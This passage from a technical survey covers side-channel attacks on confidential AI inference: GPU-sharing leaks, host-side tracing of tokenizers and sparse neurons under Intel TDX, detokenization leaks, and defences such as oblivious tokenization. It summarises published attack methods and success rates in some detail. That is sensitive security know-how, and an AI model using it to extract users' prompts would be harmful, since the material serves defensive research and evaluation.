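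Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026) later showed attacks between virtual machines that share a virtualized GPU. They used TLB contention to reveal hidden opponents in the game Counter-Strike 2 and to identify web pages open on other customers' virtual desktops.

#### A divided cache that still leaked

Hopper's version of MIG is more relevant to confidential computing because NVIDIA designed it to let a TEE occupy part of a GPU. Gu, Levine and colleagues cite a white paper figure in which NVIDIA presents cache side channels as mitigated in this design. They tested the L2 cache on an H100 with MIG enabled and confirmed that one instance could not evict another's entries.

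They did, however, find a different kind of interference, caused by *memory barriers*. These instructions make the GPU finish earlier memory operations before it starts later ones. Barriers in one instance also slow a certain type of read in the L2 cache sections of other instances by about 0.7%. The GPU issues barriers whenever a program launches a kernel, so an attacker can track a neighbour's kernel launches by timing its own reads.

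Language models launch kernels in distinctive patterns, which let the attack identify which of 20 models was running with an average F1 score of 94.28% (F1 accounts for both missed and false identifications). When GPT-Neo 1.3B handled one prompt at a time, the attack found the exact number of tokens in answers of 30 to 100 tokens 97.4% of the time. With several prompts in a batch, an attacker might learn a set of answer lengths but couldn't reliably match them to prompts. Other busy tenants also add noise. The covert version's peak rate fell from 1.57 to 0.77 kilobits per second when two other workloads each launched 3,000 kernels per second.

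The same attacks worked on an H200. Confidential mode was off in these tests because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that combined it with MIG, so the experiments don't show that a confidential instance leaks. But encrypting traffic and blocking access to memory wouldn't remove the delay that barriers cause, so a future driver would need a separate fix.

#### Shared page movement on Grace Hopper

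*PAGE404* examines NVIDIA's GH200, a Grace Hopper system with an Arm processor. The system moves frequently used pages from the processor's memory into GPU memory in three steps:

1. The GPU counts its accesses to the processor's memory. It has 256 counters, and each covers a 2 MB range.
2. After 256 accesses to a range, the GPU notifies NVIDIA's driver.
3. The driver moves the 64 KB page that the GPU accessed last into GPU memory.

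MIG doesn't divide the counters between tenants, so one tenant can take over a counter that its neighbour is using. This restarts the count and delays moving the neighbour's page. Tenants on the GH200 also share the driver because they run in containers on one operating system. If the driver is busy with one tenant's requests, another tenant's pages take longer to move.

A covert channel through the counters carried about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors. A second channel, which used driver delays, carried about 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors but worked in only about half of runs. Driver delays also revealed which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with up to 94% accuracy. When the researchers trained their classifier on one cloud provider's GH200 and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72%.

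They estimated token counts from how long the model's program ran, using driver delays to detect when it shut down. The estimates had an R² of 0.92 and a mean error of 4.6 tokens.

These figures come from 20 short prompts to Gemma 3 1B, a small model, run one at a time. The model took about 0.3 seconds per token, so an error of 4.6 tokens corresponds to about 1.4 seconds. On a service that generates a token every 25 milliseconds, the same timing error would be more than 50 tokens. A service that keeps its model running between prompts might not produce the shutdown signal.

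NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. But the attack works through the counters and the driver, so it doesn't need a shared NVLink connection. The leak's coarseness is a more persuasive reason to dismiss the risk of exposing token counts than the risk of identifying models.

The experiments did not use confidential mode. In NVIDIA's usual confidential setup, each tenant runs its own copy of the driver inside a CVM, so tenants would not share one. CVMs dividing a GPU would still share its counters unless NVIDIA partitioned those too.

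### Separate GPUs in one server

Giving each tenant a whole GPU prevents all the attacks above, but GPUs in the same server may still share connections and the CPU's memory.

#### Contention on NVLink

*Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) describes covert and side channels between GPUs that share NVLink connections in NVIDIA's older DGX servers. Its cache attacks needed access to the victim's memory on the other GPU, which tenants in separate virtual machines should not have.

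*NVBleed* (2025) covers congestion on NVLink, the interconnect between GPUs. Its contention channel carried about 70 kilobits per second with a 4.78% error rate. In another test, the researchers rented a Google Cloud server with four V100 GPUs and created two virtual machines with two GPUs each. One virtual machine could follow the other's NVLink traffic through performance counters, and the researchers used this signal in an attack to identify which 3D character the victim was rendering.

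V100s have no confidential mode. Confidential mode on newer GPUs disables the performance counters, but the timing channel is harder to rule out. Yin and Wang ran two confidential tenants on a B300 server, where both tenants' GPUs were behind the same NVLink switches. Encryption hides the data on those links but doesn't prevent congestion, so a tenant might detect a neighbour's traffic if the switches are busy enough. However, modern links are much faster and harder to saturate.

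#### Contention in the processor's memory

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao et al., 2026) showed that information can leak between GPUs without NVLink. An attacker with one GPU timed reads of its own data in host memory to learn about a language model on another GPU. The attack needed no special privileges, performance counters or access to the model's service.

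The cause is probably how a GPU finds its data in the processor's memory. An *input/output memory management unit* (IOMMU) translates the GPU's addresses and blocks access to memory that the GPU isn't allowed to use. It keeps recent translations in its own buffer. For any other address, it performs a *page-table walk*, looking up the translation in a series of tables in the processor's memory. If a model writes to many different pages, the buffer can't hold all the translations, so the IOMMU performs more walks. Those walks compete with the attacker's reads at the memory controller, so the reads take longer.

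Song and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. They used AUC to measure how well the attacker's timings separated two conditions. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same transfer rate of 4 GB/s, few pages or many | AUC 1.00, with reads 80 ns slower for many pages | The number of pages matters, as well as the amount of data |
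| IOMMU translation on, off, then on again | AUC 0.87 to 1.00 when on, 0.57 when off | The signal depends on address translation |
| Victim on the same or a different memory controller | Reads 336 ns slower on the same one, 0.3 ns on a different one | The contention occurs at the memory controller |
| GPU writing to or reading from the processor's memory | 80 ns slower for writes, less than 1 ns for reads | Mainly writes leak |

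The two GPUs in the IOMMU test had separate IOMMUs, so the attacker and victim could not have been competing for one translation buffer. The evidence for the memory controller is strong because the result was the same when the researchers moved the attacker to the server's other processor. The evidence for page-table walks is less direct because switching off the IOMMU can change other parts of the data path. The researchers could switch it off only on a workstation with two RTX 6000 Ada GPUs. They found the same kind of leak on two servers with Blackwell-generation RTX PRO GPUs, but could not confirm that it had the same cause.

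##### What the attacker learned

For a covert channel, the sender wrote to many pages to signal a 1 and paused to signal a 0. At 20 bits per second, a 512-bit message arrived without errors, and later tests had error rates of 1% to 2%. A 256-bit key would take

256 ÷ 20 = 12.8 seconds.

At 100 bits per second, the error rate rose to about 9%. An attacker could use the channel to steal the key that protects a model, but it is too slow for stealing the model itself.

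To estimate the length of an answer, the attacker measured how long its own reads stayed slow. The longer a model generates text, the longer the contention lasts. If a model needs 25 milliseconds per token, five seconds of contention suggests an answer of

5 ÷ 0.025 = 200 tokens.

The attacker has to know the model's speed. One of the models Song and colleagues tested generated only 3.06 tokens per second, so it would produce about 15 tokens in the same five seconds.

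The attacker first learned how time related to answer length from one run of a model, then used that relationship to estimate lengths in a fresh run. When the researchers set the answer lengths in advance and the attacker could separate the requests cleanly, the estimated and true lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99, so the attacker sorted the answers from shortest to longest almost perfectly. When the researchers let the model stop by itself, up to a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

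Response length can also reveal a refusal if the model refuses briefly but answers other questions at length. The best result, from 44 prompts to a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, was a balanced accuracy of 0.955. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on refusals and on normal answers, so guessing would give 0.5. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, two of three runs gave 0.65 and 0.82, and the third failed. The attack was unreliable on a Llama model and failed on a Mistral model, which rarely refused and gave long answers to forbidden questions too.

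##### When the attack failed

The attack worked in six of nine runs across the three larger models, each with a fresh victim process. In the other three, the attacker's timings drifted or the attacker could not tell where one answer ended and the next began. The requests had to be a couple of seconds apart, and the method failed when the model answered two at once, so a busy public chatbot would be a poor target.

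The processor's memory also had to be under load. An attacker can create that load, but doing so uses resources and might attract attention.

Every model that leaked kept some of its weights in CPU memory and exchanged data with it continuously. Song and colleagues also tested a more typical production setup, in which the serving software vLLM used LMCache to move parts of the key-value cache to CPU memory. They tried four configurations, including one that served 48 requests at once, and got AUC scores between 0.495 and 0.497, no better than chance. The traffic came in bursts of about 16 milliseconds, which may have been too short or too light on average to produce a signal. However, the model with the steadiest traffic ran on a different server, so the bursts may not explain the difference.

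### What pass-through removes

Pass-through prevents leaks between tenants through the caches, TLBs and compute units on the chip, because each GPU has only one tenant. But leaks can still come from memory outside the GPU, as they did in Song and colleagues' experiments, where each tenant already had a whole GPU.

It is less clear whether the attack would work against a confidential GPU. Song and colleagues showed that the channel works between processes, containers and user accounts, but they did not test separate virtual machines or confidential mode. Bounce buffers may weaken the channel. When ordinary transfers went through a bounce buffer, they found no useful signal (AUC 0.41), probably because a small buffer reuses the same pages, so the IOMMU needs few translations. In their tests, the signal kept growing until the victim used about 24 MB of different pages, while encrypted data on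 Asad and Grunseid's confidential B200 moved in pieces of about 0.5 MB.

A tenant in confidential mode probably couldn't use its GPU to take the measurements either, because the H100 has limited access to memory outside the CPR in that mode. But the attacker could rent an ordinary GPU in the same server, if the operator offers one, or take the measurements from the CPU. Song and colleagues used a program running on the CPU to detect GPU activity, with an AUC of 0.93.

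Confidential mode might also create contention at the memory controller, because copying data through the bounce buffer adds traffic there. In one test, a program on the processor slowed the attacker's reads by up to 210 nanoseconds when the program's data was too large for the processor's cache.

TDISP removes the bounce buffer on newer hardware, but it could also let the GPU write to many different pages again. Testing two confidential tenants on one memory controller, first with bounce buffers and then with TDISP, would resolve much of the uncertainty.

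None of the experiments below used confidential mode.

| Shared part | Hardware tested | Does pass-through of whole GPUs remove it? | Is a leak plausible in confidential mode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-level TLB | A30 and A100 with MIG | Yes | Unlikely on Hopper if NVIDIA's fix works |
| L2 cache, used in turns | RTX 3060, 3080 and 4060 | Yes | Only if tenants share a GPU |
| Memory barriers | H100 and H200 with MIG | Yes | Only if tenants share a GPU |
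| Page-movement counters and driver | GH200 with MIG | Yes | Through the counters, if tenants share a GPU |
| NVLink | Older GPUs, including V100 | Not if tenants share switches | Yes, through timing |
| Memory controller of the processor | RTX 6000 Ada, RTX PRO 5000 and 6000 Blackwell | No | Yes, but bounce buffers may weaken it |

### Defences and their costs

#### Whole GPUs and divided GPUs

Giving each tenant a whole GPU is the most reliable defence against on-chip leaks because no other tenant shares the chip, but a tenant who needs only one seventh of an H100 leaves the rest idle.

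Dividing the hardware between tenants wastes less, but the designers have to find every part that tenants still share. MIG's separate L2 sections stop one tenant from evicting another's cache entries, but they did not stop leaks through the TLB, barriers or page-movement counters. *Veiled Pathways* (2024) describes another channel through changes in GPU memory speed. Wang and Oswald conclude that logical partitioning alone doesn't guarantee security.

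NVIDIA could divide the parts that tenants still share in future chips, but owners of existing GPUs need software defences. For the TLB attack, Zhang, Allen and colleagues built a program that monitors for unusual contention and then disrupts the channel with its own memory accesses. Another tenant's training job took about 79 minutes with or without the program. But the program occupies its own GPU instance, and its constant monitoring uses extra power.

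A similar proposal in *Spy in the GPU-box* would divide shared resources only when performance counters indicate an attack, which avoids a permanent slowdown. It would be difficult to use here because MIG gives each instance separate counters, which may not show an attacker in another instance, and confidential mode disables the counters.

#### Scheduling and noise

If tenants take turns on a GPU, the system can empty the L2 cache at each switch. Zhang, Cai and colleagues expect a limited slowdown because switches are usually milliseconds apart, but they did not measure it. Emptying the cache doesn't help tenants who run at the same time. For them, a memory controller could keep each tenant's requests in a separate queue and serve the queues on a fixed schedule, so that one tenant's load doesn't affect another's waiting time. The controller would waste any slot that the assigned tenant didn't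 need.

A victim could defend against the barrier attack by issuing extra barriers at random to hide its kernel launches. However, Gu, Levine and colleagues warn that barriers slow memory operations much more inside the victim's own instance than in neighbouring ones. The victim could reduce this slowdown by issuing the extra barriers from a second instance, but would have to rent it. Combining many short kernels into a few long ones would also hide information, but would require rewriting software that often depends on NVIDIA's closed libraries.

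#### Separate memory controllers

Placing tenants on different memory controllers reduced the delay in Song and colleagues' test from 336 to 0.3 nanoseconds. This was a larger effect than any other defence against their attack had, and it requires no changes to the tenants' software. They did not measure the drawbacks, the main one being that a server may hold fewer tenants. Their server had six GPUs but only two processors, so if each processor's memory counts as one controller, it could hold just two tenants who distrust each other.

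The operator decides where each tenant runs, and the attestation reports described earlier don't show who else uses the same memory controller, so this defence protects tenants from each other only if the operator cooperates. A tenant who can't rely on that cooperation could rent the whole server.

#### Footprint flattening

A tenant can also hide its own signal by always using the same number of memory pages, whether or not it has real work for them. Song and colleagues call this footprint flattening. They tested it against an attacker who had retrained on the disguised signal and had to distinguish two workloads of different sizes:

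| Constant amount of memory used | Attacker's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No padding | 0.96 |
| 64 MiB | 0.70 |
| 256 MiB | 0.47 |

The last figure is no better than guessing. Setting aside 256 MiB takes a small share of memory on a server with hundreds of gigabytes, but the tenant also has to keep accessing those pages, which uses memory bandwidth and energy. Song and colleagues did not measure the effect on a real service's speed. Keeping the number of pages constant isn't enough by itself, because the signal also varies with the transfer rate once a workload uses many pages. The tenant would also have to keep the traffic going between prompts to hide when an answer begins and ends.

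## Leaks from the host processor that feeds the accelerator

The host decides when a confidential virtual machine (CVM) runs, which physical memory it gets and what else runs on the same processor. This gives it much more control than a tenant on a neighbouring GPU, which can only time its own work and infer what others are doing. The host has no such control inside a confidential H100, but every prompt passes through the processor on its way there, so a leak from the CVM can expose prompts even if the GPU is secure.

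The CVM runs a tokenizer, which converts text into tokens and back, and a scheduler, which decides which requests the GPU should process together. The host processor may also compute parts of some layers if the model is too large for the GPU's memory. The scheduler mostly handles lengths and counts, so it should reveal little about what a user wrote. The tokenizer is more exposed because it looks up pieces of the text in a table, at addresses that depend on the words.

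Moving the tokenizer onto the GPU would hide those addresses, but *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this made tokenization 631.7 times slower. A GPU is fast when thousands of threads do the same thing at once, whereas each tokenization step depends on the result of the previous one.

### Page faults and cached lines

A processor manages memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. The host sometimes needs to take memory from one virtual machine and give it to another, so Intel TDX lets it block a CVM's page temporarily. If the CVM tries to use the blocked page, a page fault stops the CVM and shows the host which page it tried to use. The host then unblocks the page and lets the CVM continue.

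A hostile host can block a confidential virtual machine's memory pages to provoke page faults. It can't read the pages, but it learns the order in which the virtual machine uses them. *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel*, a post on the forum of the blockchain company Flashbots, gives an example from a 2015 paper on Intel's older SGX. A program greets men and women with different messages, stored on different pages, so a host that sees which page the program uses learns the user's gender.

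The processor's caches can reveal the CVM's memory use in finer detail than whole pages, because they hold data in 64-byte lines and one page contains 64 of them. The host shares these caches with the CVM and can time its own attempts to read the CVM's addresses. The reads return no data, but the delay shows whether the CVM has recently used the line at that address.

*Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) identified page blocking as a possible side channel before the team had TDX hardware to test it on. Three years later, researchers used page blocking to recover prompts.

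### TDXRay and the tokenizer

Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) built TDXRay, software that runs on the host and traces the memory accesses of a CVM under Intel TDX. It needs neither physical access nor the CVM's cooperation. It relies on microarchitectural side channels, which Intel's threat model for TDX excludes. The researchers tested its methods on three generations of Intel server processors (a Xeon Silver 4510, a Xeon Gold 6526Y and a Xeon 6736P), and all three were vulnerable.

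| Method | What the host observes | Precision | Must the host use the CVM's core? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEPTrace | Which blocked page the CVM tries to use | A page of 4 KB or 2 MB | No |
| Load+Probe | How long the host's own read of a CVM address takes | A 64-byte line, with reads distinguished from writes | No |
| TSX-Probe | Whether a group of memory operations that includes such a read completes or aborts | A 64-byte line | Yes |
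| MWAIT-Probe | Whether a sleeping core wakes up when the CVM uses an address | A 64-byte line | No |

Load+Probe and TSX-Probe both work because the processor can't cache two copies of a line under different encryption keys. If the CVM has cached the line, the host's read forces the processor to remove that copy first. On the Xeon 6736P, the host's read took about 350 clock cycles when the CVM had not used the line and over 150 more when it had. TSX-Probe detects the same conflict without a timer, so changes in clock speed don't affect it.

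TDXRay combines page faults with cache measurements. The host uses a page fault to detect when the CVM is about to use an interesting page, then measures the cache soon afterwards to see which lines the CVM used.

#### Why table lookups reveal words

The tokenizer in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, stores its vocabulary in a hash map. A hash function assigns each piece of text to a bucket, which holds a short list of entries. The program goes through the list until it finds the matching entry.

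In one example from Hornetz and colleagues, the word "Hello" belongs to a bucket whose list starts with "PAINT". The tokenizer reads the entry for "PAINT", then the entry for "Hello", and stops. The vocabulary and the hash function are public, so a host that knows where each entry is stored can follow this search and identify the word from the last entry read.

The host first has to find the entries in the CVM's memory by sending its own prompts to the service and tracing what the tokenizer does. For Llama 3.2, whose 128,256 tokens occupied 2,175 pages, this took about six hours. The result remains valid until the program restarts. The method requires a known vocabulary but not the model's weights, so it also threatens private models that developers have fine-tuned from public ones.

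The trace contains more than the prompt, because the tokenizer tries many combinations of letters before it settles on the final tokens. When a combination isn't in the vocabulary, the search for it ends at an unrelated entry. But the trace also includes long stretches in which the tokenizer looks up the final tokens in order. The researchers used a language model, GPT-5 nano, to pick out these stretches.

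#### What the host recovered

In the main test, the host observed each of 500 one-sentence questions once. Hornetz and colleagues scored each recovered prompt by the number of characters that needed correcting, relative to its length. Five wrong characters in a prompt of 50 would give a similarity of 90%. In another test, the prompts were 500 invented customer profiles, and a detail counted only if it appeared exactly in the trace.

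| Result | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of the questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with less than 50% similarity | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Card number, expiry date and security code all recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

Tokenizing a question under observation took 62 milliseconds on average for Llama and 346 for Gemma, so a user would hardly notice.

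These figures assume that the host has already found the table, a step that worked almost perfectly in a separate test with Llama. The CVM had one virtual processor, and a purpose-built program received the prompts. A busy service that tokenizes many prompts in parallel would produce a more confusing trace, but the published tests don't show how much that would hinder the attack.

The tests also ran the whole model on the processor, without a GPU. Hornetz and colleagues argue that adding a confidential GPU would not stop the attack, and this seems right for any service that tokenizes in the CVM, since the leak happens before the GPU receives anything. The recovery rates might still differ, because many GPU services use Hugging Face's tokenizer library, which arranges its table differently each time it starts. Lee, Wang and colleagues expect that an attacker could still locate the entries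 by sending prompts.

The recovered prompts show that a tokenizer's access patterns can reveal its input, so AMD's argument that access patterns reveal the program rather than its more sensitive data does not hold for tokenizers. TDXRay's methods are specific to Intel, but a tokenizer's lookups depend on the input text whatever the processor.

### From a partial observation to a word

A host doesn't have to identify every token exactly. Suppose a vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, which is 2¹⁷. Picking out one of them, if all are equally likely, takes

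log₂ 131,072 = 17 bits

of information. If an observation narrows the choice to eight candidates, it has revealed 14 bits and left log₂ 8 = 3.

A language model can often supply the information that the leak leaves out. Suppose the sentence so far is "The doctor put a cast on my broken", and the candidates for the next word are "arm" and seven words that hardly fit. If the model gives "arm" a 90% chance and divides the remaining 10% equally among the others, the uncertainty falls from 3 bits to about 0.75. These reductions add up over a whole prompt. Eight candidates for each of 20 tokens allow 8²⁰ possible prompts, or about a billion billion, but very few of them make sense.

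Context helps much less with card numbers, dates and passwords, where one digit is often as plausible as another. TDXRay recovered these so well because its observations were precise. Llama's 2,175 pages held about 59 tokens each, so a page fault alone would leave about 59 candidates for a token, or nearly 6 bits of uncertainty. The cache measurement usually reduced these to one or two.

### SparSEEty and skipped neurons

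Accelerators that skip weights that would be multiplied by zero can leak their input, and so can CPU software that does the same. Each layer of a transformer contains thousands of units called neurons. In certain models, most of them output zero for any given token, so the weights the software skips depend on the token.

Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, exploited this with page faults alone. In most of their models, each neuron's outgoing weights took up

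4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes,

or two pages. A fault on one of those pages therefore tells the host that the neuron was active. The host also runs the CVM's virtual disk, so it can follow the weights into memory as the model loads. Unlike TDXRay, the attack doesn't need to send any prompts to the service, but it does need a copy of the model's weights.

SparSEEty attacks inference that runs on the CPU, not on a GPU. The victim was PowerInfer, a program that skips inactive neurons. It ran in a TDX CVM with 16 virtual processors, on a server with two Xeon Gold 6548Y+ chips. The attack used an H100 only afterwards, to work out the text from the recorded faults.

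Monitoring a neuron shows whether it is active for each token. In principle, 15 well-chosen neurons could distinguish 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tokens, just enough for a vocabulary of 32,000. Real neurons provide less information because few are active for half of tokens. A neuron that is active for 1.48% of tokens, the average in the sparsest model, provides about 0.11 bits per token.

Jo and colleagues chose a set of neurons in the first layer that together carried the most information. To recover the text, they used the model to rank next tokens by probability, then took the first one that activated the same neurons. They measured accuracy with BLEU, which scores overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. When they monitored 100 neurons, BLEU was above 0.95 for all five models and all five sets of prompts, and the attack recovered answers as well as prompts. Monitoring slowed the service by 3.7% to 7.2%.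 Monitoring every neuron in the first layer would have slowed it by 33% to 114%, which an operator's customers might notice.

A reader couldn't correct the mistakes from context. With fewer neurons monitored, "19 April 1984" became "19 April 2001", and one "November" became "September".

Fine-tuning public models with small private adapters gave only modest protection. Four of the five models still had BLEU scores of at least 0.98 with 200 neurons monitored, and the fifth, OPT-6.7B, reached 0.91 with 400.

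Two of the models, Llama 2 and Gemma, don't naturally produce many zeros, so Jo and colleagues modified the software to discard the smallest half of the activations in each layer, as some proposed optimizations do. Their results for these two models don't apply to services that run the models unmodified.

#### When only part of the model is on the CPU

Running the whole model on a GPU would defeat this attack, but services with too little GPU memory may run the less active neurons on the CPU. Jo and colleagues tested what an attacker could learn from the least active half of the neurons. For three models, 50 of these neurons were enough for a perfect score. Nemotron-3-8B reached 0.90 with 400, but OPT-6.7B reached only 0.03 because its most informative neurons were in the more active half.

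A confidential GPU therefore protects a model's layers from page-fault attacks only if those layers run on it. Serving software can move layers to the host processor to save memory or money, and customers may not know when this happens.

### Detokenization outside a TEE

The model's answer leaves the GPU as a series of token numbers, which the CPU converts back into text. llama.cpp looks up each token in a table of 40-byte entries, so the token's number determines which address the CPU reads. Hornetz and colleagues expect that the host of a TDX machine can observe these lookups too, but they did not test it.

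Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, attacked this step on an ordinary laptop and desktop without a TEE. The attacker was an unprivileged program running on the same physical core as the language model. It could send its own prompts to the model to learn how the cache behaved, but it could not trigger page faults.

It also observed much less detail than a hostile host could. The core's smallest cache has 64 sets, so even observing one set perfectly gives only 6 of the 17 bits in the earlier example and leaves about 2,048 candidates. In practice, a classifier given a single measurement identified the right token less than 1% of the time. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained a language model to translate whole sequences of measurements into text.

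For full answers to general questions, another language model classified 57% to 87% of the reconstructions as matching the original in meaning, depending on the machine, the software and the model attacked. For medical answers, the range was 60% to 93%. The attack succeeded less often when the attacker had only the first 32 tokens.

These rates probably overstate what an attacker would learn. The judge accepted one reconstruction in which fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome had become cyanobacteria and fungi. The researchers also assembled most of the test sequences from separately recorded measurements of each token. When they attacked a running instance of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, the success rate for the start of an answer was 30%, compared with 62% in the matching controlled test.

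The study still matters for confidential computing because a host has better tools than this attacker had. If an unprivileged program can recover the gist of an answer from such poor measurements, a CVM's detokenizer needs protection as much as its tokenizer.

### Oblivious tokenization

The simplest constant-time lookup reads the entire table every time, so the addresses it reads don't depend on the text. With 131,072 entries of 16 bytes each, every lookup reads about 2.1 MB. At 10 GB per second, a long prompt that needed 10,000 lookups would take about two seconds to tokenize.

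Hornetz and colleagues instead stored Llama 3.2's vocabulary in oblivious RAM (ORAM) and found that tokenization took 53 to 369 times as long, depending on the maximum entry length. They considered this acceptable for short prompts because tokenization still took only microseconds per token, much less time than running the model.

Lee, Wang and colleagues were less satisfied when they tested a faster tree-based ORAM, which slowed the tokenizer by a factor of 19.3. Users waited an average of 3.1 times as long, and up to 5.1 times as long, for the first word of an answer. The two assessments are compatible because the delay grows with the length of the prompt, so a user might not notice it with a one-line question but would with a long contract.

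Their own design, OTRO, uses an older method called square-root ORAM:

1. The software stores the table in a secret random order and reads one location per lookup.
2. It keeps each entry it has read in a small private store, which it scans in full before every lookup.
3. If it needs the same entry again, it takes it from the store and reads a dummy location instead, so the host never sees a repeated address.
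4. When the store is full, the software shuffles the whole table again.

Steps 1 to 3 made tokenization only 3.6 times slower, but adding shuffling made it 114 times slower. In the basic design, a table with 400,000 blocks needs a new shuffle after about 632 lookups (√400,000).

Because a tokenizer's table never changes, OTRO can keep several copies of it, each in a different order, and use one while it shuffles the others in the background. It also divides long prompts into chunks, so that the GPU can process one chunk while the CPU tokenizes the next. Lee, Wang and colleagues ran OTRO in a TDX CVM with an H100, which they treat as part of the TEE. For prompts of realistic length, Llama, Qwen and the larger Gemma model produced their first word as quickly as with an unprotected tokenizer. The copies take up extra memory, and the shuffling uses extra processor time.

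The host can still learn the prompt's length and roughly how many lookups it needed. OTRO also doesn't hide how long instructions take, and its accesses while assembling each word may reveal the word's length and number of tokens. One comparison in the code still branches on the data, so information about the data could leak through the processor's branch predictor. The developers say a different instruction would fix this.

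### Avoiding shortcuts that depend on the input

Many common optimizations skip unnecessary work, and what a program skips can reveal its input. To make OTRO oblivious, Lee, Wang and colleagues had to disable a cache of recently tokenized words, because a cache hit would show that a word had appeared before. They also turned off an option in Llama 3.1's tokenizer that handles a word faster if it is a single token.

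The same principle applies to SparSEEty. A service can stop skipping neurons, but it may lose up to a twofold speedup, according to research that Jo and colleagues cite. Jo and colleagues also suggest storing the weights in a random order inside an encrypted file, so the host can't tell which page belongs to which neuron. This would slow the service less, but an attacker who can send prompts could learn the new order by watching which pages the service accesses. Shuffling a detokenizer's table or restarting the program has the same weakness. The attacker has to start again, but that took Weiss and colleagues only 250 prompts and about six minutes.

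Another option is for the user's device to tokenize the text, send the token numbers to the CVM, and convert the answer back into text, so that the CVM has no text to look up. This should remove both leaks with little slowdown, but the device would need the right vocabulary for every model, and the service could no longer filter or search the text without converting the tokens back into text in the CVM.

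### Restricting what the host can do

*Single-stepping* lets the host interrupt a CVM after every instruction, which makes other side channels much more precise. Intel's trusted TDX module tries to prevent this. When it detects signs of single-stepping, it runs a random number of the CVM's instructions before returning control to the host, so the host can't tell how far the CVM has got.

*TDXdown* (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024) bypassed Intel's original single-stepping detector by slowing the processor's clock. Intel then replaced the detector with one that counts instructions. *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) predicted the new mechanism's random choices and single-stepped a CVM with over 99.99% accuracy. However, each step takes 3.7 milliseconds, so stepping through a million instructions would take more than an hour, and a service could detect the attack with a time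 limit.

Limits on single-stepping wouldn't have stopped TDXRay or SparSEEty, because neither uses it. These limits also don't stop TELESCOPE, a 2026 attack that monitors a CVM through performance counters shared by the two halves of a physical core. TELESCOPE leaked memory contents at 52.6 bits per second.

Disabling simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share a core at the same time, should stop TELESCOPE and would stop the attack by Weiss and colleagues. It wouldn't stop TDXRay, which can take its measurements on the CVM's core after a page fault pauses the CVM. Weiss and colleagues cite a performance loss of 25% to 35% from disabling the feature.

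More effective changes would have to come from Intel. The Flashbots post proposes that the TDX module stop hosts from blocking private pages. The operator then couldn't reclaim memory from a running CVM, which would be a drawback for a cloud company but not for a customer who rents the whole server. Alternatively, the module could notify the CVM of suspicious faults, as SGX has been able to do since 2023, and the CVM could shut itself down. Hornetz and colleagues suggest changing the caches so that lines with different encryption keys can coexist, which would remove the conflict behind Load+Probe and TSX-Probe but require new processors.

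A CVM can also look for signs of an attack itself, such as unusual numbers of cache misses. But such a monitor would have to tolerate normal variation, and SparSEEty's slowdown of 3.7% to 7.2% could easily look like the effect of a busy server. MWAIT-Probe is even harder to detect because it causes no page faults.

### Can customers carry the burden?

Intel and AMD leave software developers to prevent these leaks. For example, SecurityWeek reported that AMD's advisory on leaks through performance counters told developers to avoid secret-dependent memory accesses and control flow "where appropriate". OTRO shows that following this advice is technically feasible for a tokenizer. It appeared within weeks of TDXRay's presentation and made no measurable difference to response times in its main tests. But it took a team of specialists to build, protects one part of the service, and still needs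 independent testing.

A large AI company could adopt something similar. It controls its own serving software, can keep every layer on the GPU and can test for leaks with TDXRay, whose source code is public. Hornetz and colleagues warned Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI about the attack in November 2025.

Most customers can't realistically be expected to find and fix these leaks themselves. A hospital that installs a standard language-model server in a CVM is unlikely to know that the server's tokenizer uses a hash map, or that a new version now skips neurons. It also can't change the TDX module, because the processor accepts only code signed by Intel.

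The developers of shared software are better placed to add an oblivious mode. Weiss and colleagues found that llama.cpp and Hugging Face's libraries supply the tokenizers for many other programs, so adding the mode to those two projects would protect many services at once. The developers would also have to check each new optimization for leaks, and they have little reason to do so if most of their users don't run confidential services.

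Users who only send prompts to a provider's confidential service depend on the provider to do this work. Attestation can show them which software the CVM is running, but they still need an expert to determine whether that software's memory accesses reveal the prompt.

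## Physical attacks on memory, chips and emissions

TDXRay and SparSEEty run entirely as software on the host. Someone who can touch the server can also attach equipment to it, at three levels of difficulty:

- *Recording a bus or memory socket.* The attacker puts an interposer between a memory module and its socket, or taps the PCIe link. The data there are normally encrypted.
- *Measuring power or electromagnetic emissions.* The attacker records by-products of the computation. Chips compute on plaintext, so encrypting the memory doesn't help.
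- *Opening the chip package.* The attacker tries to reach the wiring inside, including the connection to an H100's unencrypted HBM.

NVIDIA promises protection only against basic attacks such as bus snooping, and it depends on Intel and AMD to protect the CPU's memory. The cheapest successful attacks target that memory.

### The same value always looks the same

On the PCIe link, two identical prompts have unrelated ciphertexts. Memory encryption in current server processors lacks this protection. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, identifies deterministic encryption, with methods such as AES-XTS, as a major root cause of the recent interposer attacks. For a 16-byte block of plaintext P, AES-XTS computes

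C = AES_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where T is a number that depends on the block's physical address. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next. The same value at the same address therefore has the same ciphertext every time, until the key changes.

Suppose a program stores the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address, and an observer records four writes (the ciphertexts here are invented):

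| Write | Value stored | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 8c1f… |
| 2 | Yes | 3ea7… |
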